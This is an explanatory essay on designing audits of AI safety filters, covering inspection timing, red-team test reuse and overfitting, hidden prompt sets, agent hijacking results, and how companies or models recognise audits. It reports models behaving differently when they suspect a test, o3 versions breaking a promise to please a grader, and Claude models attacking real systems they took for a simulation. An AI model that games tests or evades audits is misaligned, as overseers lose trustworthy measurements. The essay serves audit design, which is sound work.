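Eeckhout and colleagues tested their theory on speeding data from the Belgian province of East Flanders. Police there announce a section of motorway and a six-hour period, but not which direction of traffic they will monitor or exactly where the radar will be. They generally hide the radar, and may also use a second one elsewhere without announcing it. Drivers therefore know where to be careful but can't slow down for one camera and then speed up again.

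The best timing also depends on the inspector's goal. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a firm whose quality can change between inspections and whose income depends on its reputation. If the regulator mainly wants to know the firm's current quality, it should inspect at regular intervals, because an inspection soon after the last one would reveal little new. If it mainly wants to keep the firm working hard, it should inspect at random, with the same chance of an inspection every day, no matter how recent the last one was.

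A regular schedule weakens a firm's motivation just after an inspection, when the next one is far off, and encourages what Varas and colleagues call "window dressing" just before the next one. Choosing one random date in each quarter doesn't fully solve this, because a firm inspected in the first week knows it won't be inspected again for the next twelve weeks.

When both aims matter, Varas and colleagues find that the regulator should leave a firm alone for a fixed period after each inspection, then inspect some firms at once and put the rest into a pool for random inspections. This result assumes that an inspection always reveals the firm's true quality. The Chilean inspections did not meet this assumption, because inspectors missed much of the hidden fish.

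In other models, the best timing depends on the kind of work and the rules around it. Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, consider an employer who will dismiss a worker if an inspection finds them shirking. Regular inspections are best if the work mainly brings breakthroughs sooner, and random ones if it mainly delays breakdowns. Maintaining a safeguard seems closer to delaying breakdowns. But Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, find that predictable inspections produce the most compliance when firms also have to be encouraged to report their own breaches. In their model, the regulator suspends the regular inspections while a firm is reporting a breach.

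### When every user shares one filter

None of these experiments involved software, and AI products differ from market stalls in ways that could change the results. An alcohol check mainly affects the shop that receives it, but an AI company can use the same filter for millions of people and update it for everyone at once. For example, Anthropic trained a new classifier after Amazon researchers reported a single bypass, and it could protect Fable 5's users everywhere. An audit that leads to a real repair can therefore do far more good than a visit to one shop.

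A defence against inspection can spread just as quickly. Each Chilean fish vendor had to learn how to fool the inspectors, and inspectors could move on to a circuit where the vendors had never seen them. If an AI company worked out which topics and phrasings an auditor preferred, it could tune its filter to them once, and the auditor would meet that filter on every account and in every city. A company might learn as much from one detailed audit report as a fish vendor learned from four visits, which is a reason to be careful about reusing prompts.

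However, the company can't learn how to pass from tests it doesn't notice, even frequent ones. The Chilean vendors learned from the inspectors, whom they could see, but not from the mystery shoppers, who visited each circuit about three times. An AI auditor could likewise send requests through ordinary accounts every week but report to the company only occasionally.

If an auditor doesn't report a weakness, the company can't repair it and users remain exposed. Unreported tests also encourage better safeguards only if the company knows that audits happen and that bad results will have consequences. In Chile, the shoppers measured the deterrent effect of visits by separate inspectors. An AI auditor who tries to both deter and measure has to decide how long to keep a finding private, and may have to report a serious one immediately.

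Deterrence would probably fade differently too. Clerks gradually become careless after a check, whereas a filter's protection can change suddenly when the company releases a new model or adjusts how readily the filter blocks. It can also weaken gradually as people find new ways to misuse the product. A good result may therefore stop being informative as soon as the next release comes out. In the terms of Varas and colleagues' model, a new inspection can reveal a lot at the time of a release, while random audits between releases would help to keep the company's attention on the safeguard.

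Lazear's condition can help an auditor decide how much to announce if each kind of harm, such as cyberattacks or self-harm, is treated as a stretch of road. An auditor with a small budget who kept every topic secret might not influence a company that considers the chance of being caught too small to matter. Announcing a few topics could at least improve protection in those. The auditor could still keep the actual prompts secret, as the Belgian police do with the position of the radar.

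Announcing the topics might lead the company to move staff to them from other topics. This does no harm if the company was already neglecting the others, like the drivers in Lazear's example who speed everywhere. But if it was protecting users reasonably well on every topic, the announcement could make some users less safe.

Announcing an exact date is riskier for software than for a hospital. A hospital can't easily train new nurses for a two-day inspection, but an AI company could make its filter stricter for the week of a test and relax it afterwards, when customers complain about unnecessary refusals. The company would have a reason to do this only if the result mattered, so the Danish trial offers little reassurance about tests that affect sales or regulation. An auditor could check for this by sending both harmful and harmless requests during the announced test and again on a secret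 date. If the company had simply made the filter stricter for the test, the filter would block more of both kinds during the test.

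## What happens to a red-team test when it is used again?

Once a developer has trained a safeguard on the failures that a red team found, the same test no longer measures how well the safeguard would handle new attempts. It can still show whether the fixes work. Hidden tests stay informative for longer, but they can also become less informative if the developer keeps adjusting the safeguard in response to the scores.

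### Running the old failures again

Suppose a red team sends a product 1,000 harmful requests and 200 of them succeed. The developer trains the safeguard on those 200, and the new version blocks all but four of them. If it still blocks the other 800, its block rate on the test has risen from 80% to 99.6%, but nobody has tried it on new requests yet. It may now do much better on those too if it has learned what the 200 had in common, but it will still block only about 80% of them if it has just learned to recognise the 200.

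Rerunning attacks that once got past a safeguard shows whether the known holes are still closed. A new release can undo an earlier repair, so a developer has good reason to rerun all of these attacks before each release. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the bypass that Amazon researchers reported is a result of this kind of test.

An AI model can answer the same request differently each time, so even a check on a repair needs a fair baseline. In an extreme case, each of the 1,000 requests has a 20% chance of succeeding on any attempt, and the red team saves the 200 that succeed. If it sends those 200 to the same product again, only about 40 will succeed, so the block rate on the saved requests rises from 0% to 80% without any repair. A tester can avoid crediting the developer for this rise by sending the saved requests to the old version several times and using the resulting block rate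 as the baseline.

Attacks that worked on an older model can also be too easy for a newer one to resist, even if the newer model has never seen them. The security company Gray Swan took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in a red-team contest and retried them on all 13 models in the contest. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while attacks that had worked on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. A strong new model is therefore likely to score well on a test built from a weak old model's failures.

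### New attacks on an AI agent

A US government test of AI agents that do tasks such as handling email found a very large difference between old attacks and new ones. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the results in January 2025 in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. In agent hijacking, an attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read, so that the agent does something harmful instead of its task.

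The institute used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks and attacks, to test agents running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This version resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest known attack worked 11% of the time. Red teamers from the institute and its British counterpart then developed new attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of tasks from a simulated office and tested them on the remaining office tasks. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in AgentDojo's three other settings, which simulate travel booking, a messaging service and a bank.

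The agent blocked 89% of attempts with the old attack and 19% with the new one. This 70-point difference isn't a test gap in the strict sense, because the new attacks were harder. The red team had designed them for this model, whereas the old ones came from earlier tests, so the result gives no reason to think that Anthropic had trained on AgentDojo. But real attackers can also study a new model's weaknesses, so the old attack's 11% success rate would have been a badly misleading estimate of what they could achieve. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of twelve published defences, likewise found that attackers who adapt to a defence can get past it, and criticised the common practice of testing on a fixed set of known prompts.

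A repeated test also has to use the same number of attempts as the original. On five hijacking tasks, the average attack success rate was 57% with one attempt per task and 80% with 25. A developer who compared an old result from 25 attempts with a new one from a single attempt could mistake the difference for an improvement.

### How scores drift when a developer sees only the total

Even if a red team kept its prompts secret and told the developer only the overall score, the developer could use that score to decide what to change, test the new version on the same prompts, and repeat. The developer would learn a little about the hidden prompts from each score, much as the Chilean fish vendors learned something about the inspectors from each inspection.

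How much the scores can mislead depends on whether the developer reacts to them. Suppose a developer tests $k$ versions of a filter on $n$ hidden prompts. If the developer chose all the versions beforehand, the chance that any one score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$, and the chance that at least one of the $k$ scores is that wrong is at most $k$ times as large. Because of the exponential, a small increase in $\varepsilon$ makes up for a large increase in $k$. If the developer instead uses earlier scores to choose later versions, which statisticians call adaptive use, this argument fails. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, give the largest error to expect in each case, ignoring constant factors:

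$$\text{not adaptive: } \sqrt{\frac{\log k}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{adaptive: } \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

With 1,000 prompts and 100 versions, these come to about 0.07 and 0.32.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how someone could reach the adaptive rate without any skill at the task. Suppose a contestant has to label 1,000 hidden prompts as harmful or harmless, knowing nothing about them. The contestant submits many lists of random guesses and keeps the ones that score above 50%, which beat chance by about 1.3 percentage points on average. The contestant then labels each prompt by a majority vote of these lists. The small advantages add up, so the final list does well on the hidden prompts, even though the contestant would still be guessing on any new ones.

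The table compares the two rates with rough estimates of the scores random guessing would achieve on 1,000 prompts. On new prompts, each of these scores would be about 50%.

| Lists submitted | Not adaptive, $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ | Adaptive, $\sqrt{k/n}$ | Score of the best single list | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 52% | 52% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 54% | 57% |
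| 1,000 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 55% | 71% |

With 100 lists, the majority vote gains 7 points rather than the 32 the formula gives, because the formula leaves out the constants. The formulas are better at showing how the error grows. Going from 100 lists to 1,000 adds about one point to the best single list but 14 to the majority vote.

### Making a hidden set last longer

An auditor can slow this down by revealing less. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces Thresholdout, a procedure that controls access to a holdout, a set of test items kept apart from the training data. The developer can use the training data freely but can learn about the holdout only through Thresholdout.

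An auditor could reuse a hidden set of test prompts on a safeguard roughly as follows. The company has its own set of practice prompts, and for each new version of the safeguard, the auditor compares the block rates on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as one percentage point, the auditor reports only the practice rate. If they differ by more, the auditor reports the hidden rate with a small random error added. The auditor also adds random noise to the threshold so the company can't work out exactly where it is. After a fixed number of hidden-rate reports, the auditor stops answering and needs new prompts.

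A company whose practice scores are accurate learns almost nothing about the hidden set, so it can have very many versions checked, but a company that keeps tuning its filter to the practice prompts uses up the budget. According to *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015), the number of times an analyst can use the holdout grows roughly as the square of its size, so a set with twice as many prompts could be used about four times as often. Feldman and colleagues explain that adding noise also reduces the adaptive error from $\sqrt{k/n}$ to about $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$. With $n = 1{,}000$ prompts and $k = 100$ versions, the error falls from 0.32 to 0.10, again ignoring constants.

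However, the constants are large enough to matter in practice. For 95% confidence that 100 answers will all be within 10 points of the truth, the formula in Dwork and colleagues' main theorem requires about 1.4 million hidden items, even with a budget of one. The theorem covers the worst case, so a much smaller set may well work, but an auditor with 1,000 prompts can't rely on the guarantee.

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler. It gives a contestant a new score only if the latest entry beats their previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Its worst-case error grows roughly like $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$ for $k$ entries and $n$ test items. With 1,000 items, that is 0.17 after 100 entries and only 0.21 after 10,000. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder has a weakness that can severely inflate scores when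 the test set is small, as a set of hand-written red-team prompts often is.

The Ladder also hides declines, because it repeats the old score if a company's new filter is worse than its old one. A contest organiser only needs to know each team's best entry, but an auditor needs to know when protection has got worse. An auditor could use the Ladder to decide what to tell the company, but would need to record the real scores and act on any serious fall.

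### Why image tests and Kaggle contests wore out slowly

Reuse has done much less damage to some well-known tests than the worst-case formulas allow. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two sets of labelled images that researchers had used to compare programs for almost ten years. They followed the original collection and labelling procedures as closely as they could. Every program scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

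The best programs generally lost less accuracy on the new images than the older, weaker ones, and the ranking hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the top program fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much simpler method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. If researchers had gradually tuned their programs to the old images, the latest programs should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder, and they could almost exactly reproduce the original ImageNet scores by choosing only the easiest new images.

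Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, provides a better-matched comparison. It randomly divides each test set into a public part, on which contestants see their scores throughout the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 contests and found little sign that contestants had overfitted to the public part. Even among the best entries, the effect on accuracy was usually less than one percentage point. One contest had 35,247 entries and 249,344 public test items. The adaptive formula would give an error of 0.38 if a single contestant had made all those entries, but the public and private scores were almost the same.

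There were exceptions. One contest had only 90 public test items, and another had about 4,000 items that came from just seven people. Red-team sets can have both problems, since they are often small and may contain many near-copies, as AdvBench does. People can also tune to a larger test if they try. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team in a Higgs boson contest that adjusted its program semi-automatically to improve its public score. The team came first in the public ranking and eighth in the final one.

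Blum and Hardt suggest one reason why the damage is usually small. Contestants who only check whether their latest entry clearly beats their best one are using the test much as the Ladder would, even if the website shows them every score. Feldman and colleagues found another reason, that a test is harder to exploit when each question has many possible answers. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, and their best attack on it inflated a score by only about 3 points after 5,000 tries. A filter can usually only block or allow, so a test of it lacks this protection.

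None of this evidence is reassuring about developers who train on the failures. Kaggle's contestants could see the test items but not the correct answers. A developer who receives a red team's successful requests knows that the correct answer to each is to block it, and can train on all of them at once. The formulas for repeated use don't describe this case, because a single round of training could raise the score on those requests to nearly 100%. Recht and colleagues mention training on the test set as the extreme case of adapting to it, and they found no sign of even the milder forms in the image tests. Their results and Kaggle's are more relevant to a company that sees only its total score on a hidden set.

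### AILuminate's public and hidden prompts

AILuminate, the best-known safety test with hidden prompts, comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs benchmarks for the AI industry. It covers 12 kinds of harm, including violent crime, self-harm and hate. For each language, MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* reports 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons divided them into the two sets.

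MLCommons offers the practice prompts for "iterative in-house alignment" to the benchmark, so it expects companies to tune their systems to these prompts. Comparing a system's scores on the two sets could therefore reveal a test gap. If MLCommons divided the prompts at random, the two sets should also be about equally difficult, a condition that GSM1k's creators worked hard to meet.

This comparison would miss some kinds of tuning, though. The practice and official prompts came from the same suppliers, who followed the same instructions. A filter that had learned the suppliers' style would do well on both sets but worse with real customers. An auditor would need prompts from other writers to detect this.

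Companies can also take an online practice test, which uses a random sample of about half the full benchmark set, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*. If that sample includes official prompts, a company's system receives some of them before the official test. That would seem to conflict with the claim in insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) that no tested model gets advance access to specific evaluation prompts. Both could be true if the company never sees the prompts its system receives, but an auditor would have to take that on trust.

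MLCommons (2026) expects the hidden set to become less useful over time and has reserve prompts to replace worn-out ones. An independent rating of 26 AI benchmarks gave AILuminate 75 out of 100 for longevity, compared with a median of 5. During 2026 MLCommons has been building a system that replaces prompts when the data show a problem, for example when nearly every model passes them or they no longer separate good models from bad ones. It also plans to recruit many more writers, which could make the prompts more varied in style.

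These signs alone can't show why a prompt has stopped being useful. Models might all pass it because their safeguards have improved or because their makers have trained them on it. MLCommons could distinguish these explanations by comparing scores on the old prompts with scores on equally difficult reserve prompts that no company has received.

### Prompts in the company's logs

A prompt can stop being fresh even if the auditor never publishes it. To test a product such as ChatGPT, an auditor has to send the prompt to the company's servers, where the company may record it. Staff could find it when they search for misuse, or it could end up in the training data for the next filter. The company might train on the prompt without knowing it came from an auditor, because training on recent harmful requests is a sensible way to improve a safeguard.

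*Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), a review of research on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, found that in about 42% of the papers it examined, researchers had leaked test data to the models, exposing a total of about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks. OpenAI therefore had the opportunity to train on those items, but the review doesn't show that it did.

An auditor usually can't check what a company does with its logs, so it is safest to treat every prompt as known to the company once its servers have received it. The prompt is still fresh for other companies unless someone shares it, and the auditor can keep using it to check repairs at the first company. But if the auditor uses another company's AI model to grade the replies, that company receives the prompts too.

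*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government AI institutes), advises evaluators that keeping questions or answers private reduces contamination, although it doesn't cover safeguard testing. A contract in which a company promises not to log an evaluator's prompts can also reduce the risk. But then the company knows about the test, and the evaluator has to trust it to keep the promise.

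Google is trying a technical way to keep test prompts secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test in August 2026 of a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a sealed computing environment, which hides the evaluators' prompts from Google and the model's parameters from the evaluators. MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute are among the partners. If the seal works as intended, evaluators could reuse the same prompts on several versions of a model without revealing them, and would only need to limit what Google could learn from the scores.

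But a test of a sealed model may leave out the product's other safeguards, such as account monitoring and age checks. To test all the safeguards together, an auditor still has to send prompts through the company's own servers, and needs new prompts for the next audit.

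## Can the company or the model tell that it is being audited?

Companies and AI models can both recognise some tests. A company can identify an auditor by the accounts they use, as Uber did with city officials in 2014, while a model mostly relies on the conversation. When asked, current models identify conventional tests almost every time, but they do much worse with conversations built from real users' messages. Models that notice a test tend to refuse harmful requests more often, so an auditor whose test is noticed will probably overestimate how well the product protects its customers.

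### Uber's Greyball

Uber started operating in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014, while officials were demanding that it stop until the city had written rules for such services. City enforcement officers tried to order rides through the app. Uber had a tool called Greyball that could refuse rides to chosen accounts or show them no available cars. Fortune (2017) reports that Uber used it in Portland to block 17 accounts, 16 of them belonging to government officials, and to deny 29 ride requests from the officers.

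Uber's Greyball tool identified the people doing the testing, rather than the test itself as Volkswagen's software did. Officers who saw no cars had no obvious reason to suspect that Uber was blocking them, because ordinary riders sometimes see none either. According to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017), the blocking lasted two weeks, but the city didn't investigate it until March 2017, after The New York Times had revealed the tool. Uber then promised to stop using Greyball against regulators.

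The Portland Mercury reports that 26 of the 29 requests came from one account. Once Uber had tagged that account, the officers learned almost nothing new from further requests made with it.

### Traces an AI auditor leaves

An AI company can see much more about its users than their messages, and an auditor's accounts could stand out in several ways.

| Trace | What could give the auditor away |
|---|---|
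| Account age | Several accounts opened in the same week, with no earlier conversations |
| Payment | A card belonging to a university or testing organisation, or one card used for several accounts |
| Network address | Requests from an office or a rented server, not a home or mobile connection |
| Volume | Hundreds of requests a day, most of them harmful |
| Repeated wording | Nearly identical prompts from different accounts, or prompts from an earlier audit |

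These traces can distort an audit even if nobody at the company is looking for auditors. OpenAI, for example, is stricter with accounts it rates as higher risk, and one of its safeguards combines warning signs from different conversations. An auditor who sends 50 harmful requests from one account could be mistaken for a dangerous customer and face stricter safeguards from then on. The later results might be accurate for a persistent misuser, but they would overstate how well the safeguards stop someone asking for the first time.

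### Checking which model answered

A company could also give a recognised auditor a different model from the one its customers use. Researchers have studied a similar problem, model substitution, in which a provider charges for one model and answers with another. The substitute might be a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a retrained version or an unrelated model, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025).

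*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a way to detect whether a service has substituted another model for the genuine one. The auditor sends each prompt to the service once and runs a genuine copy of the model on it many times. The auditor then scores all the answers with a formula and notes where the service's answer ranks among the genuine ones. If the service uses the genuine model, its answers should be equally likely to fall at any rank. The prompts can be ordinary questions, which makes it harder for the provider to recognise the audit and switch to the genuine model.

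A provider that replaces only some answers is harder to catch, because honest providers also run the same model with slightly different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a method for finding individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model at any reasonable randomness setting. Other tests that allowed for the same honest variation could not detect a provider that replaced 10% of answers with only 200 requests. An API-TAIL audit also uses 200 requests, costs less than $0.16 in charges, and takes a few minutes of computing.

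Both methods need a genuine copy of the model, which outsiders have only if the developer lets people download it. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), customers and outside auditors of a commercial service can usually use only its ordinary interface. Even if auditors confirm the model's identity, the filters around it may not be the ones the company tested.

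Ordinary questions may not reveal a switch to another model that happens only for risky ones. For example, when Claude Fable 5 refuses a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting those refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall score on one company's tests only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. An auditor who checked the model's identity with everyday prompts would seldom encounter Opus 4.8, even though it might answer many of the prompts used to test the safeguards.

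### How well models recognise tests

To measure evaluation awareness, researchers often show a model finished conversations and ask whether each came from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 study used 1,000 conversations from 61 sources and tested nine leading models. That study scored each model by AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test conversation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where an AI agent uses tools.

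Li and colleagues tested 12 newer models on 746 conversations, 413 of them from tests. They had 20 ways of asking whether a conversation came from a test, and for each model they used up to five that worked best on a sample of the conversations. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. The scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2025 because the conversations were different.

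Conventional tests can be much easier to spot than these averages suggest. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify conversations from coding, mathematics and alignment tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from each type of test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. None of these tests measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, and tests that do might be easier or harder to recognise.

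Williams and colleagues also took real conversations, cut them off after one of the user's messages and had the model write a new reply. GPT-5.2 labelled at most about 14% of these as tests, no more than 2.6 times the rate for real conversations.

A false alarm rate of 5.38% would make it hard to find an auditor from the conversations alone. If one conversation in 10,000 came from an auditor and the detector flagged every auditor conversation, it would also flag about 540 real conversations for each of those. A company would need other traces, such as payment details, to narrow down the flagged conversations.

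A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. To find out whether it does, researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one of its highest reasoning settings, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo told OpenAI that, partly for this reason, Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests were not substantial evidence either way.

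Astra's reasoning mentioned tests much less often when OpenAI replayed real coding tasks from its own staff. It did so in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the various models that had originally done the work. So the replays still differed from real use in some way that Astra could detect.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained two models to use a certain coding style more often in test-like settings. They then removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning. The models still used the style more often in those settings, by 7.0% for one and 65.3% for the other.

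### Whether recognising a test changes refusals

The clearest evidence on refusals comes from giving models the same prompts with and without a notice that the prompts are part of a safety test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) did this with four models in English and five Indian languages. The notice raised refusals of harmful prompts by 13.8 percentage points on average and refusals of harmless ones by 3.9. A realistic auditor would not give such a notice, and a model that only suspects a test might react less.

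Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied how often a model refuses harmful requests when it suggests, unprompted, that it is being tested. They ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts, chosen because they made the model mention tests especially often. It refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it described a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it described a test of its safety.

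Some prompts may cause both more suspicion and more refusals, for example because they are more blatant. When every prompt counts equally, the gap in refusal rates between responses that don't mention a test and those that mention a safety test shrinks from 45 points to 35. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences about being tested into the model's reasoning, but their paper is inconsistent about which kind of sentence raised refusals. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), other researchers have changed how often models comply with harmful requests by altering the models' internal signals of being tested.

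How much this inflates a block rate depends on how often the model suspects a test in the audit and in ordinary use. If these shares are $p_{\text{audit}}$ and $p_{\text{use}}$, and suspicion raises the block rate by $\Delta$, the inflation is

$$I = (p_{\text{audit}} - p_{\text{use}})\,\Delta$$

If $\Delta$ is 13.8 points and a model suspects a test as often as GPT-5.2 did when asked, a conventional test would overstate the block rate by about 13 points, while one based on real conversations would overstate it by about one point at most. This estimate combines results from different models and assumes that a model acts on every suspicion it would report if asked. Still, it suggests that realistic prompts could remove most of this error.

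The companies' own reports mostly cover behaviour other than refusals. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models did, but with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, describes a stronger effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed some of that model's internal signals for fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

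OpenAI checked whether Astra misbehaved less than GPT-5.6 Sol in coding replays because it was aware of being tested. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out the tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Test awareness that appeared in the models' reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but Astra might still have behaved better because it recognised tests without mentioning them.

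### Models that learn to please a grader

The way companies train models may lead them to behave differently in tests. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader (usually a program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model might learn to do what its developers intended or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

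Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

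In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from early in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions also sided with the grader more on questions of coding style, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

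A safeguard trained with a grader could develop the same weakness. If a model learns to refuse whatever it predicts a grader would penalise, it may refuse reliably in tests that resemble its training but less reliably with customers. More training of the same kind might not help, because the model would already be getting high scores.

But Højmark and colleagues didn't test refusals of harmful requests, and the o3 versions lacked the safety training that a company would normally add before release. The experiment also changed what the models believed the grader wanted, not whether they believed there was one, so it can't show how they would behave if they thought nobody was grading them.

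A model that tries to please a grader can also misjudge what the grader wants. OpenAI gives the example of a model that recognises a safety test but wrongly concludes that it should follow every instruction. Recognising the test would then make the model look less safe than it is.

### Models that mistook the real internet for a simulation

The opposite mistake, treating real use as a test, has already caused harm. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

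Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic reran the model from various points in the incident with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real.

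Two other models made different mistakes. An internal research model decided that it was using a replica of the entire internet. It then realised that it wasn't and stopped, but in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

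In July, Anthropic attributed the first three incidents to the models apparently believing that their targets were part of the simulation. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs, and that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. An auditor should also be careful about using a model's written reasoning to decide whether it noticed a test.

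The models ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's products, so the incidents don't show how often customers would see such behaviour. But they suggest that telling a model it is in a test can make it more cautious or more reckless, depending on the task. Astra attacked outside targets in simulated exercises and often considered that it might be in a simulation, but the UK AI Security Institute had trouble telling whether this suspicion made it more cautious or more reckless. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the exercises overstate the danger.

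### Measuring whether anyone noticed the audit

Before an audit, the auditor can test whether a classifier can tell the planned probes from ordinary conversations. Williams and colleagues did something similar to improve their simulated coding sessions. They showed another model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first and 49.5% after they gave the simulator more information, such as the original files. A rate of 50% would mean the model couldn't tell them apart. In OpenAI's later test of Astra, the rate was 42.6%.

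An outside auditor could get real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Most of these conversations are harmless, so a classifier could find the probes just by looking for harmful requests. The auditor would therefore have to compare the probes with real harmful requests in WildChat.

The model's replies can also reveal whether a conversation is an audit. Li and colleagues found that every model they tested judged conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use. Replacing the last few replies with new ones didn't remove such differences. WildChat's replies come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it would be safer to show the classifier only the users' messages. Even if the classifier can't tell audits from real use, a better one might, and the company can also use signs outside the text.

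A sudden rise in the block rate during the audit could mean that the company has recognised the auditor's accounts. Suppose one account is suspended and the block rate on the others jumps from 70% to 90%. The auditor can open new accounts with no visible link to the old ones and randomly divide the remaining prompts between the old and new accounts. If the block rate on the new accounts is about 70%, the company is probably treating the old ones differently, perhaps only because an automatic system has rated them as high risk. If it is also 90% on the new accounts, the company has either changed the safeguard for everyone or learned to recognise the auditor's prompts. Testing prompts from a different writer could help to show which.

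The auditor should choose the dividing date from an outside event, such as the suspension, not by searching the results for the biggest jump. Block rates vary by chance, so that search will usually find a jump somewhere.

To check whether the model recognised the audit, the auditor can repeat some prompts at the end, adding a statement that they are part of a safety test. If refusals rise, the model probably wasn't treating all of the original prompts as tests. If they don't, either the model doesn't react to tests or it had already recognised this one.

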